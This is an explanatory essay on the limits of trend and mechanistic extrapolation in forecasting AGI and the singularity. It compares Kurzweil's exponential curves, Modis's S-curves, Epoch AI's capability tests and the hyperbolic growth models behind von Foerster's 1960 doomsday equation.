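# Limits of mechanistic extrapolation in forecasting artificial general intelligence and the technological singularity

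## What forecasts of AGI and the singularity claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast that earlier models of human affairs stop applying. Forecasters have put dates on both since the 1960s. Some extrapolate by extending a pattern in past data, such as the steady rise in computer speed, into the future. Others build mechanistic models, which represent causes and effects as fixed relations between a few quantities, and use them to calculate what will happen. Critics from complexity science, economics and the study of technology object that technology, societies and human minds keep changing one another, so these patterns and relations may not hold.

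How much the objection weakens a forecast depends on what the forecast claims, and forecasts that use the same term, such as "AGI" or "singularity", often claim quite different things.

### What counts as AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. The list follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. A system that scores 100% qualifies as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both.

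OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*). Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic value, and they do not offer their score as a predictor of automation. A system could therefore meet either standard without meeting the other.

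Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI in two ways. Some definitions concern what a system can already do, and others what it can learn to do. The definitions also differ in scope, covering all tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the human tasks that matter. The researchers think most of these definitions are flawed. One that covers everything computable is impossible to meet, and one that covers "most valuable work" would need an ever-growing set of tests. The researchers also deny that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is superb at chess by human standards but poor by the standards of a good program. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has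 enough of these.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools.

The forecast date of AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, has one level for agents that handle most human cognitive domains and a higher one for agents that handle all of them. Years could separate the two levels, so two forecasters who expect the same machines at the same time can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The survey reports that Morris and colleagues, after comparing nine definitions, defined AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it, so AGI in their sense does not require consciousness.

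### Three meanings of "singularity"

The term "singularity" entered the subject through a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The term has since gained more meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine and emphasizes three: an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and accelerating change. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same three-way distinction in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

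The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

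The philosopher Chalmers (2010) later set out the argument in three steps in *The Singularity*. He argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of motivation, or people actively preventing it. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers grants for simplicity but others might not.

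The idea of the singularity as a horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", so a limit to extrapolation is part of what he means by the word. His forecast extends the hardware trend up to that point but does not rely on it, or any other trend, afterward.

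The strictness of this limit is debatable. The strong version, as Yudkowsky summarizes it, is that predicting a superhuman mind requires a mind at least as good, just as predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at Deep Blue's level. This is true of single moves, but a spectator who could not predict any of them could still predict that Deep Blue would beat an amateur. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise expects a society near the singularity to become incomprehensible to present-day humans, though some general aspects of it would stay predictable.

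Vinge's date also has a weakness unrelated to horizons, which is its reliance on hardware trends. Chalmers doubted that these trends were a good guide at all, because he thought the bottleneck was software. Vinge saw part of the problem, since he expected the software to involve many false starts. He also described a future in which the hardware curves flatten because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

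Accelerating change, the loosest of the three meanings, is the idea that technology helps produce more technology, so people who judge by the recent past will underestimate how much change is coming. In the strong form, change follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date future inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky associates this form with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his "law of accelerating returns".

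Accelerating change in this form invites forecasters to find a curve and extend it. Good's argument invites them to extend a mechanism. If machines can improve machines once, the forecaster assumes that they can keep doing so, and works out how fast. These two kinds of extrapolation often appear in the same books, but they fit together less well than that suggests. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099 contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, because faster designers should bend the curve upwards. Good's mechanism is a forecast about machines, and he did not claim to foresee what society would become. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, he wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way".

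### Three ways to forecast the same road

Suppose a town wants to know how many cars will use its ring road in ten years. The road carries 20,000 cars a day, and the count has been growing by 3% a year. If that growth continues, the road will carry about 26,900 cars a day. The method is simple because it needs no theory of why people drive, but this also means that nothing in the forecast would show if their reasons changed.

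An engineer might instead model the causes of the traffic, starting with the number of households, cars per household and trips per car. Each extra car slows the others by a known amount, and at a given delay a given share of drivers takes the train. With this mechanistic model, the engineer can answer questions that can't be answered from the trend, such as what happens if the town gains 2,000 homes. But the relations in the model stay fixed, so the share of drivers who switch to the train after a twenty-minute delay is the same in year ten as in year one.

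In a real town, people respond to traffic and to forecasts of it. The council reads the forecast and widens the road, and builders put up houses beside it. Navigation apps send drivers through back streets until residents demand speed bumps. A large employer whose staff keep arriving late lets half of them work from home. The town is a complex system, meaning that its many parts interact and adapt to one another, which makes the behaviour of the whole hard to derive from the parts. A forecaster who accounts for this will seldom give a figure like 26,900, and is more likely to give a wide range or a list of conditions under which traffic would rise or fall sharply.

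Forecasts of AGI use all three approaches. A straight line through the two scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, 27% for a 2023 model and 57% for a 2025 model, reaches 100% before 2030. Two points are too few for a reliable trend, and more might not make the extrapolation reliable, because both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which is worth a tenth of the total. The total can pass 90% only if that ability starts to improve, and past scores of zero don't indicate when it will.

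Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a mechanistic account of three ways in which AI systems could speed up their own development: by improving AI software, by improving chip technology, and by increasing chip production. The delays differ because better software requires only training a new model, whereas more chips require new factories. The account therefore allows software progress to accelerate while chip production lags, which a trend line cannot express. These feedback loops are part of a complex system of companies, governments, investors and users, who all react to what AI systems do and to each other.

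Sandberg makes a decent case for simple models, arguing that they force people to state their assumptions and that the predictions may matter less than seeing how the outcome changes when an assumption does. But a model with fixed rules can still be unpredictable. Sandberg describes a small market model by the researcher Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in turn, round after round. Nobody in the model learns or changes habits. With some settings the market settles down, but with others it cycles or becomes chaotic. When it is chaotic, small errors about the starting point grow exponentially and prediction fails.

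### Feedback and the shape of growth

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. Positive feedback amplifies a change. On the ring road, for example, a wider road brings more houses, which bring more cars, which lead to calls for an even wider road. Negative feedback dampens a change, as when traffic jams push drivers onto trains and so relieve the jams. The terms don't imply approval or disapproval. Good's argument relies on a positive loop in which better machines design still better ones. A negative loop may counteract it, since each discovery can leave the remaining ones harder to find.

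The balance between such loops shows in the growth rate, meaning growth as a share of present size. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential:

X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here X₀ is the starting size, t is the time elapsed and d is the constant doubling time. Traffic on the ring road, growing at 3% a year, doubles about every 23 years.

If the rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling, growth is logistic, and the graph is an S-curve. Sandberg gives the equation for knowledge:

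X′(t) = r · (K − X(t)) · X(t)

X′ is the amount added per unit of time, r is the rate constant, and K is the upper limit, here all there is to know. While X is small, the bracketed term hardly changes, so growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when X is half of K. After that, each year adds less than the one before, and X approaches K without passing it.

If the rate rises with size, growth can be hyperbolic:

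N(t) = C / (T − t)

In the formula C/(T − t), C is a constant, T is a fixed date and t is the current time. If C and T are both 10 and time is measured in years, the quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after five years, 4 after another two and a half, and 8 after another fifteen months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at year ten the formula gives infinity.

The same crowding appears in an argument about computers that Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter remarks that if the argument holds, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through acceleration instead of the slowdown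 people usually expect. He reserves the word "singularity" for infinite change in finite time. He thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent that, but not a finite intelligence explosion that goes far beyond human level.

### What a model leaves out

Some feedbacks are easier to include in a cause-and-effect model than others. Drivers choose between car and train every day, so someone can count their choices and put them into an equation. A council's decision to widen a road is harder to model because it may happen only once and may depend on the forecast itself.

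Forecasts of the singularity have handled the equivalent decisions in two ways. Chalmers leaves them out of his argument, counting them among the defeaters, and says that considerations internal to AI cannot rule them out. Vinge includes them in his argument and treats them as fixed. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He may be right, but this is a claim about how societies behave, as strong as the claim about hardware, and he had no comparable curve to support it.

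Leaving a feedback out of a forecast can make it wrong or only less certain. If a traffic engineer ignores the weather, daily traffic will scatter around the forecast, but the average will still be right. Ignoring the trains, however, will make the engineer overestimate traffic whenever jams get bad enough for drivers to switch. Sandberg, responding to the charge that singularity models assume technological determinism, compares them to population models, which nobody calls biologically deterministic for omitting the details of individual lives. He adds that large-scale technological trends have often been stable. His reply is fair when the omitted details average out, as the weather does, but not when the model omits a feedback that always acts in the same direction and strengthens as AI improves. For example, a government could tighten its rules with each gain in capability, slowing progress,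 or investors could respond to each gain with more money, speeding it up.

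## Exponential curves and S-curves fitted to the same history

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor behind the law of accelerating returns, and Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, make opposite forecasts from much the same history. Kurzweil fits an exponential curve and expects a singularity in the 2040s, while Modis fits an S-curve and expects change to slow down from about now. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes their disagreement as one about which curve to choose. It also reports Kurzweil's view that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

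### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, calculates how many instructions per second $1,000 in constant dollars would buy from each of 49 famous calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. He plots the results on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. His points curve upwards because the doubling time kept shrinking, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year when he wrote.

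Kurzweil explains the bend with a small feedback model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. He assumes that power rises in proportion to knowledge, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to all the computing people do:

V = c₁ · W

W′ = c₂ · N · V

If spending stays constant, knowledge grows at a constant rate and computing power grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, producing what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. His printed solution is slightly wrong because its exponents multiply out to t², a milder acceleration than his assumptions imply, but the curve he fits to the machines is a true double exponential. By extending that curve, he expected $1,000 to buy the processing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around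 2049. The curve never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and that the singularity will look like a rupture only to people with present-day minds.

Kurzweil accepts that each single technology reaches a limit. In his account, Moore's law is an S-curve that would end no later than 2019. But integrated circuits were the fifth technology to continue the exponential trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors, and each time one of these approached its limit, another replaced it. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. On this view, the exponential is a series of S-curves, so the fact that chips cannot shrink forever does not refute it.

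A critic has to challenge the handovers from one technology to the next instead. Kurzweil counts at least four, but all are in computing, which he chose when its continued improvement was already well known, so they don't show how often replacements arrive on time in general. He expects more handovers because each generation of tools helps build the next and changing markets keep supplying new problems and options. That is a reason to expect continued progress, but it gives much less reason to expect the next technology to arrive just when the old one stalls, and without that timing the smooth curve breaks.

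Kurzweil also traces the acceleration back through biological evolution to the first cells. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) fits a similar exponential curve to the amount of functional, non-repeated DNA in major groups of organisms, plotted against the time when each group arose. On a log scale the points lie close to a straight line, with a doubling every 376 million years. Extended back to a single pair of DNA letters, the line puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Since the Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, Sharov and Gordon conclude that life came here from elsewhere. Other biologists suggest that early evolution went faster because there was no competition, in which case the line doesn't hold outside its data. None of the points comes from that early period, so we can't tell from the graph which explanation is right.

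### Modis's 28 milestones

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022) updates an analysis Modis first published in 2002, which uses events instead of machines. He had distilled thirteen sources into 28 "canonical" milestones, most of which are clusters of related events. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, dated to 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

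To draw a curve he needs a number for each milestone. He defines complexity as a system's capacity to incorporate information at a given time, or more loosely as how hard the system is to describe. Nobody can measure this for a whole civilization, so he goes round the problem. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. Then he assumes that all 28 are equally important, because all are of the highest importance. The added complexity follows from the dates alone:

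ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

Here ΔCᵢ is the complexity that milestone i adds, I is the importance that all milestones share, and ΔTᵢ is the number of years to the next milestone. The cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor is dated to 1950 and the internet to 1995, so with I set to 1 the earlier cluster adds 1/45, or 0.022. The internet has no value until the next milestone occurs. The method produces 27 numbers that measure how closely the milestones are spaced.

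Modis then fits two curves. One is an exponential. The other is the derivative of a logistic, a bell shape that rises, peaks and falls, which he uses because the accumulated complexity should follow an S-curve. On the horizontal axis he puts the number of the milestone, not the calendar year, since the early ones lie billions of years apart and the late ones decades. The two curves describe the data about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent point. They imply very different dates for what comes next:

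| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis prepared the update for a symposium in September 2021. The exponential curve implied that about five new milestones on the scale of the internet should have occurred by then, but he could see none. He took this as evidence for the S-curve and against the singularity.

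It is good evidence against the curve he fitted, but that curve is more extreme than the word "exponential" suggests. Each gap in his exponential column is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by a finite date, about 2022, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Growth that is exponential in milestone number is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time. In 2001 Kurzweil claimed that the time between major shifts halves every decade, which gives a finite number of shifts in any century. The missing milestones of 2009 to 2021 count against extending the crowding of the milestones, which Kurzweil did use as evidence, but not against his curve for computing power.

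### How the choice of milestones shapes the curve

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. His logistic fit had predicted the next milestone for 2033 and the exponential fit for 2009, so the logistic missed by ten years and the exponential by fourteen. He then refitted the logistic curve to a shorter list of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. Adding AI and revising the list moved his forecast for the following milestone from 2078 to between 2050 and 2052, more than 25 years earlier.

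The choice of milestones strongly affects the result. Modis recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. If he had agreed and dated its impact to 2008, the internet's gap would have been 13 years and its complexity 0.077, more than three times the value for the previous cluster. There would have been no sign of a peak, and the exponential's date of 2009 would have been nearly perfect. Without Facebook, the gap runs to 2023, the complexity is 0.036, and the bell curve fits well. No measurement can settle whether Facebook should count. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) includes social media in the AI milestone, so it creates no gap of its own.

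Some of the crowding of milestones towards the present comes from how Modis groups events. His 2025 list condenses 128 events, drawn from Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, a Nobel laureate's list, a list Modis made with a colleague, 25 suggestions from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, and a few additions from other scientists. He sorts the events into time bins that get wider the further back they go, which he needs to fit 700,000 years on one graph, and each peak becomes one milestone. As a result, two events fifty years apart in the twentieth century can form separate peaks, while two events a thousand years apart in the Stone Age fall in the same bin. The older dates also differ between lists. The longer list dates fire to 325,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* emerged, while the shorter one dates it to 700,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens*.

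Modis raises a version of the objection himself, conceding that people remember recent events better than old ones and that this alone could produce an exponential pattern. A historian in 1900 would have seen milestones crowding towards 1900. He replies that the most important events don't get forgotten, and that the half-dozen milestones since the Renaissance largely determine the fit anyway. That is a reasonable answer about forgetting, but it also means that a curve with three adjustable constants depends mainly on about six dates, and the latest of these are the disputed ones. By 2026 Modis was calling the method a heuristic and the assumption of equal importance a simplification, although he still defended both.

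The same objection applies to Kurzweil, who presented the data behind these 28 milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as evidence of acceleration. The list is no better evidence for runaway acceleration than for a peak. His computing data are more reliable, because others can check the price and speed of each machine, and anyone who suspects his choice of 49 machines can add more. But he still chose which quantity to measure. Speed per dollar shows how cheap computing became, and the claim that it also measures progress in general is a separate one.

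### Why early data cannot tell the curves apart

Modis found two curves that fit the past about equally well and disagree completely about the future. This is what one should expect of an exponential and a logistic, as an invented example shows. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. Without a ceiling it follows the exponential e^(0.5t). With a ceiling of 1,000 it follows the logistic

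X(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999 · e^(−0.5t))

The table adds a second logistic with a ceiling ten times as high.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.34 |
| 8 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 51.8 |
| 12 | 403 | 388 | 288 |
| 16 | 2,981 | 2,297 | 749 |

After eight years the exponential is at 54.6 and the lower logistic is at 51.8, a gap of about 5%. If the measurements are off by 10% either way, nobody can tell which curve produced them. After 16 years the exponential is at 2,981, about four times the logistic's 749.

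The ceiling slows logistic growth in proportion to the share of it already used up. At year 8 that share is 5%, so the growth rate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47. The ceiling has had almost no effect yet, so the data contain almost no information about it. Absolute growth in the lower logistic peaks at about year 14. A forecaster who waits until then can make a decent estimate of where it will end, but half the growth is over by that time and the forecast is less useful.

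More data points don't help much if they all come from the early years. Even a thousand readings from before year 4 would have to be accurate to well under one per cent to distinguish the three curves. A high goodness-of-fit score doesn't help either, since all three curves would have one.

### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply S-curves to AI directly. Their main data are the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. One logistic doesn't describe this history well, because AI research has had booms and slumps, so they add several together:

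L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a size aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ, when it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ. The best fit has three waves, with midpoints around 1957, 1993 and the middle of 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI grew fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future. As a cross-check, they fit a single logistic to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023 and get a midpoint near the end of 2024.

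The three waves explain 99.96% of the variation in the number of systems, against 98.5% for a single logistic and 94.5% for an exponential. But the log-periodic power law, a formula that researchers on financial bubbles use for growth that builds up to a critical date, explains 99.95%. On the Akaike criterion, which penalizes a formula for having more adjustable constants, the two are practically tied at 168.6 and 168.9. The waves do have much smaller percentage errors, mostly because of the early years, when the counts were low. So a curve with a singularity fits the data almost as well as the three waves do, although the same data supposedly rule out a singularity.

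The predicted peak also lies outside the data, which stop in 2023. Like someone at year 13 of the invented example, Jin and colleagues were estimating a midpoint that hadn't arrived. Their own results suggest how uncertain this is. When fitted separately, academic systems have their latest midpoint in 2017, joint projects in 2021 and industrial systems in 2022, but the fit to the total puts it in 2024. The third-wave sizes of these categories add up to about 1,190 systems, whereas the fit to the total gives 1,665.

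Counting notable AI systems won't soon show whether AI has slowed since 2024. With the fitted constants, the third wave adds about 96 systems a year at its peak, about 91 a year two years later and about 60 in 2030. A drop of five systems a year is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, so even a complete count through 2026 could barely test the forecast. It is more useful to compare the forecast with what AI systems can do, which is also what a claim about the singularity depends on. The evidence on capabilities goes against a peak in 2024.

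### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A fair way to choose between curves is to hide part of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which one predicts the hidden part. In April 2026 the research organization Epoch AI did this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using four measures of AI capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model;
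- the time horizon, from the evaluation organization METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

Epoch AI compared eight curves fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, where a straight line means exponential growth. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Quadratic, power-law and exponential curves were among those in between. Two of the eight allowed the slope to change. One had a single break, with its position estimated from the data. The other used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and another for all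 other models.

The test simulates forecasting from successive points in time. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fits all eight curves using only models released up to June 2024 and measures how far each curve misses the later results. It then adds one more observation and repeats the procedure. The main score is the average miss over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four different ways, for example using record-setting models only or the main numbered releases of three large companies, and its broad conclusions did not change.

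Progress had accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and these models then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions, and adds that the earlier data covered only about a year, which is too little for a reliable comparison.

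This test is better than any of the fits to milestones because it scores each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. It still has limits. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. The three accelerating measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training is easier. The researchers also separated reasoning models from others only after reasoning models had appeared, so the best curve couldn't have predicted when that change would come.

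None of the eight curves was a logistic, so the test doesn't compare an S-curve with an exponential. It is still relevant because the growth rate of a single logistic with a fixed ceiling can only fall, whereas the time horizon's growth rate is rising if its logarithm is speeding up. A second S-curve starting on top of the first could produce that rise. Reasoning models look rather like the handovers in Kurzweil's account, in which a new method speeds up progress, although a couple of years of data on three related measures is weak evidence for a law of history.

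Jin and colleagues could reply that they counted systems, not abilities, or that reasoning models are the breakthrough they allowed for. With the first reply, they could keep their curve but would have to give up their conclusion about the singularity. The second would make their forecast very hard to refute, since they could call any continued growth a new wave. Their model is also closer to Kurzweil's than they suggest. The three waves have sizes of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, as expected from a chain of S-curves while the overall trend is still rising. They and Kurzweil disagree about whether a fourth wave will come in time to continue that trend, and a fit to the first three cannot show whether it will.

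### Does every exponential become an S-curve?

People often answer forecasts of AGI by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true, or nearly true, of physical quantities, and it rules out literal infinity. Kurzweil agrees, and expects even computation as a whole to meet the limits of matter and energy, though not in this century. But the answer doesn't specify when the curve will bend or how high it will be by then. In the invented example, ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 both produce S-curves, but at year 16 one curve is three times as high as the other.

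The height at which an S-curve levels off matters most for a forecast of AGI. A curve that levels off below the abilities of skilled people means no AGI by that route, while one that levels off far above them includes AGI and perhaps much more. The two can look the same while they are still rising.

The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate even when one is known to exist. In 2005 Modis fitted a logistic to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that about 92% of Americans now use the internet and that the share is still rising. Modis had offered the figure as notional and warned that later data could change the curve. But his estimate was about twenty points too low even in an easy case, where the measure is a percentage and cannot exceed 100. A measure like the time horizon has no such obvious maximum.

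To estimate when growth will reach its ceiling, or how high that ceiling is, a forecaster needs a reason from outside the curve, such as a shortage of chips, electricity or training data. Jin and colleagues argue that growth in computing hardware and data will fall short after 2035, which would hold back the training of larger models. Their evidence is two more fitted logistic curves, one for the number of transistors on graphics chips and one for the number of internet users.

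## Growth laws that reach infinity at a date

A forecaster who expects hyperbolic growth also needs a reason, independent of the curve, why the growth rate should rise as the quantity gets larger. One such reason, for which there are two thousand years of data, is that people invent technology, technology lets the land feed more people, and more people invent more technology.

### How people and technology speed each other up

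Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, describe a simple model of this feedback loop by the economist Michael Kremer. It makes three assumptions:

- People live at subsistence level. When output rises, the population grows until output per person is back where it was.
- Output depends on technology (A) and population (L), in proportion to (A · L)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. If technology stays the same, doubling the population less than doubles output.
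- Technology grows in proportion to both population and existing technology, so A′ = B · L · A, where B is a constant. More people have more good ideas, and new ideas build on old ones.

Under the first two assumptions, each 1% improvement in technology supports about (1 − α)/α per cent more people. Under the third, technology improves at the rate B · L. Together they give

L′ = ((1 − α) / α) · B · L²

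Because L′ is proportional to L², a population twice as large also has twice the growth rate, which makes the growth hyperbolic. The acceleration comes from feedback between population and technology. If the population were fixed, technology would only grow exponentially, and if technology were fixed, the population wouldn't grow at all.

### How little feedback it takes

Kremer's result is one case of a more general growth law:

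x′ = a · x^(1+e)

Here x is the growing quantity, a is a constant and e is the strength of the feedback. If x rises by 1%, its growth rate rises by about e per cent. Economists call this kind of number an elasticity. Exponential growth has an e of 0, and Kremer's model has an e of 1.

To find the date of the infinity, divide both sides by x^(1+e) and integrate from the starting size x₀. For any e above zero, the result is

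x^(−e) = x₀^(−e) − e · a · t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, and x becomes infinite when it reaches zero. That happens at

t* = 1 / (e · a · x₀^e)

The term a · x₀^e is the initial growth rate. If that rate is 2% a year, the time to infinity is 50/e years. The table shows three cases, all starting from a size of 1.

| Feedback strength e | Size after 25 years | Size after 45 years | Infinite after |
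|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 10.0 | 50 years |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 500 years |
| 0 | 1.65 | 2.46 | never |

After 25 years, the last two rows differ by about 1%, which is less than the error in most historical data, yet only one of them leads to infinity. Johansen and Sornette stress that any positive e, however small, is enough to produce a singularity. So a claim that growth is heading for one may depend on a value of e that the data cannot distinguish from zero. When e is that small, the date is also centuries away, and the forecaster has to assume that the feedback will stay equally strong until then.

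Two feedbacks that are each too weak to make growth reach infinity at a date can also do so together. Johansen and Sornette consider an economy with a fixed population in which knowledge and capital help each other grow. In their model, θ is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to existing knowledge, and β is the elasticity with respect to capital. Suppose θ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. If capital were constant, the percentage growth rate of knowledge would keep falling, because θ is below 1. But capital grows too, and the formula reaches infinity whenever θ + β exceeds 1, as it does here. Someone who studied each feedback separately would miss this. Models of AI systems speeding up AI research depend on the same kind of sum.

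### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. They wrote that their descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

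They knew about the S-curve and had a reason for rejecting it. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can talk to each other and form coalitions, and von Foerster's group argued that a larger population might therefore be better at overcoming its environment, up to the point where humanity acts like a single player in a game against nature. They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

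N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01, almost exactly Kremer's value. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the formula reaches infinity, so the first one after 1960 was due around 1993. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%, which is good for data of this sort.

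The exact day was not a serious forecast. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had an error of five and a half years either way. The decimals in 2026.87 do correspond to mid-November, but the error is too large for them to identify a day.

When its creators ran the formula backwards, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back, which is surely right, but it could also lose its meaning in the future.

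The table compares the formula with population figures for the years after 1960. The dates at which the population passed each billion come from Johansen and Sornette, and the United Nations figure for 2024 comes from Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The right-hand column gives the formula's value for the middle of each year.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
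|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 76 |

This forecast was impressively accurate for about thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it came closer than many projections by demographers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to the predicted date. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994. The two accounts differ by only a year or so, and estimates of world population aren't accurate enough to show which is right.

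The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.7% that the formula required. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by only 1.7% a year, when the formula required 2.2%. The growth rate had peaked around 1970 and was now falling, whereas the feedback loop implies that it should keep rising. But the rapid growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the formula, and that lead took two decades to disappear. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed on his website). He was right about the total, even though the mechanism behind the formula had already stopped working.

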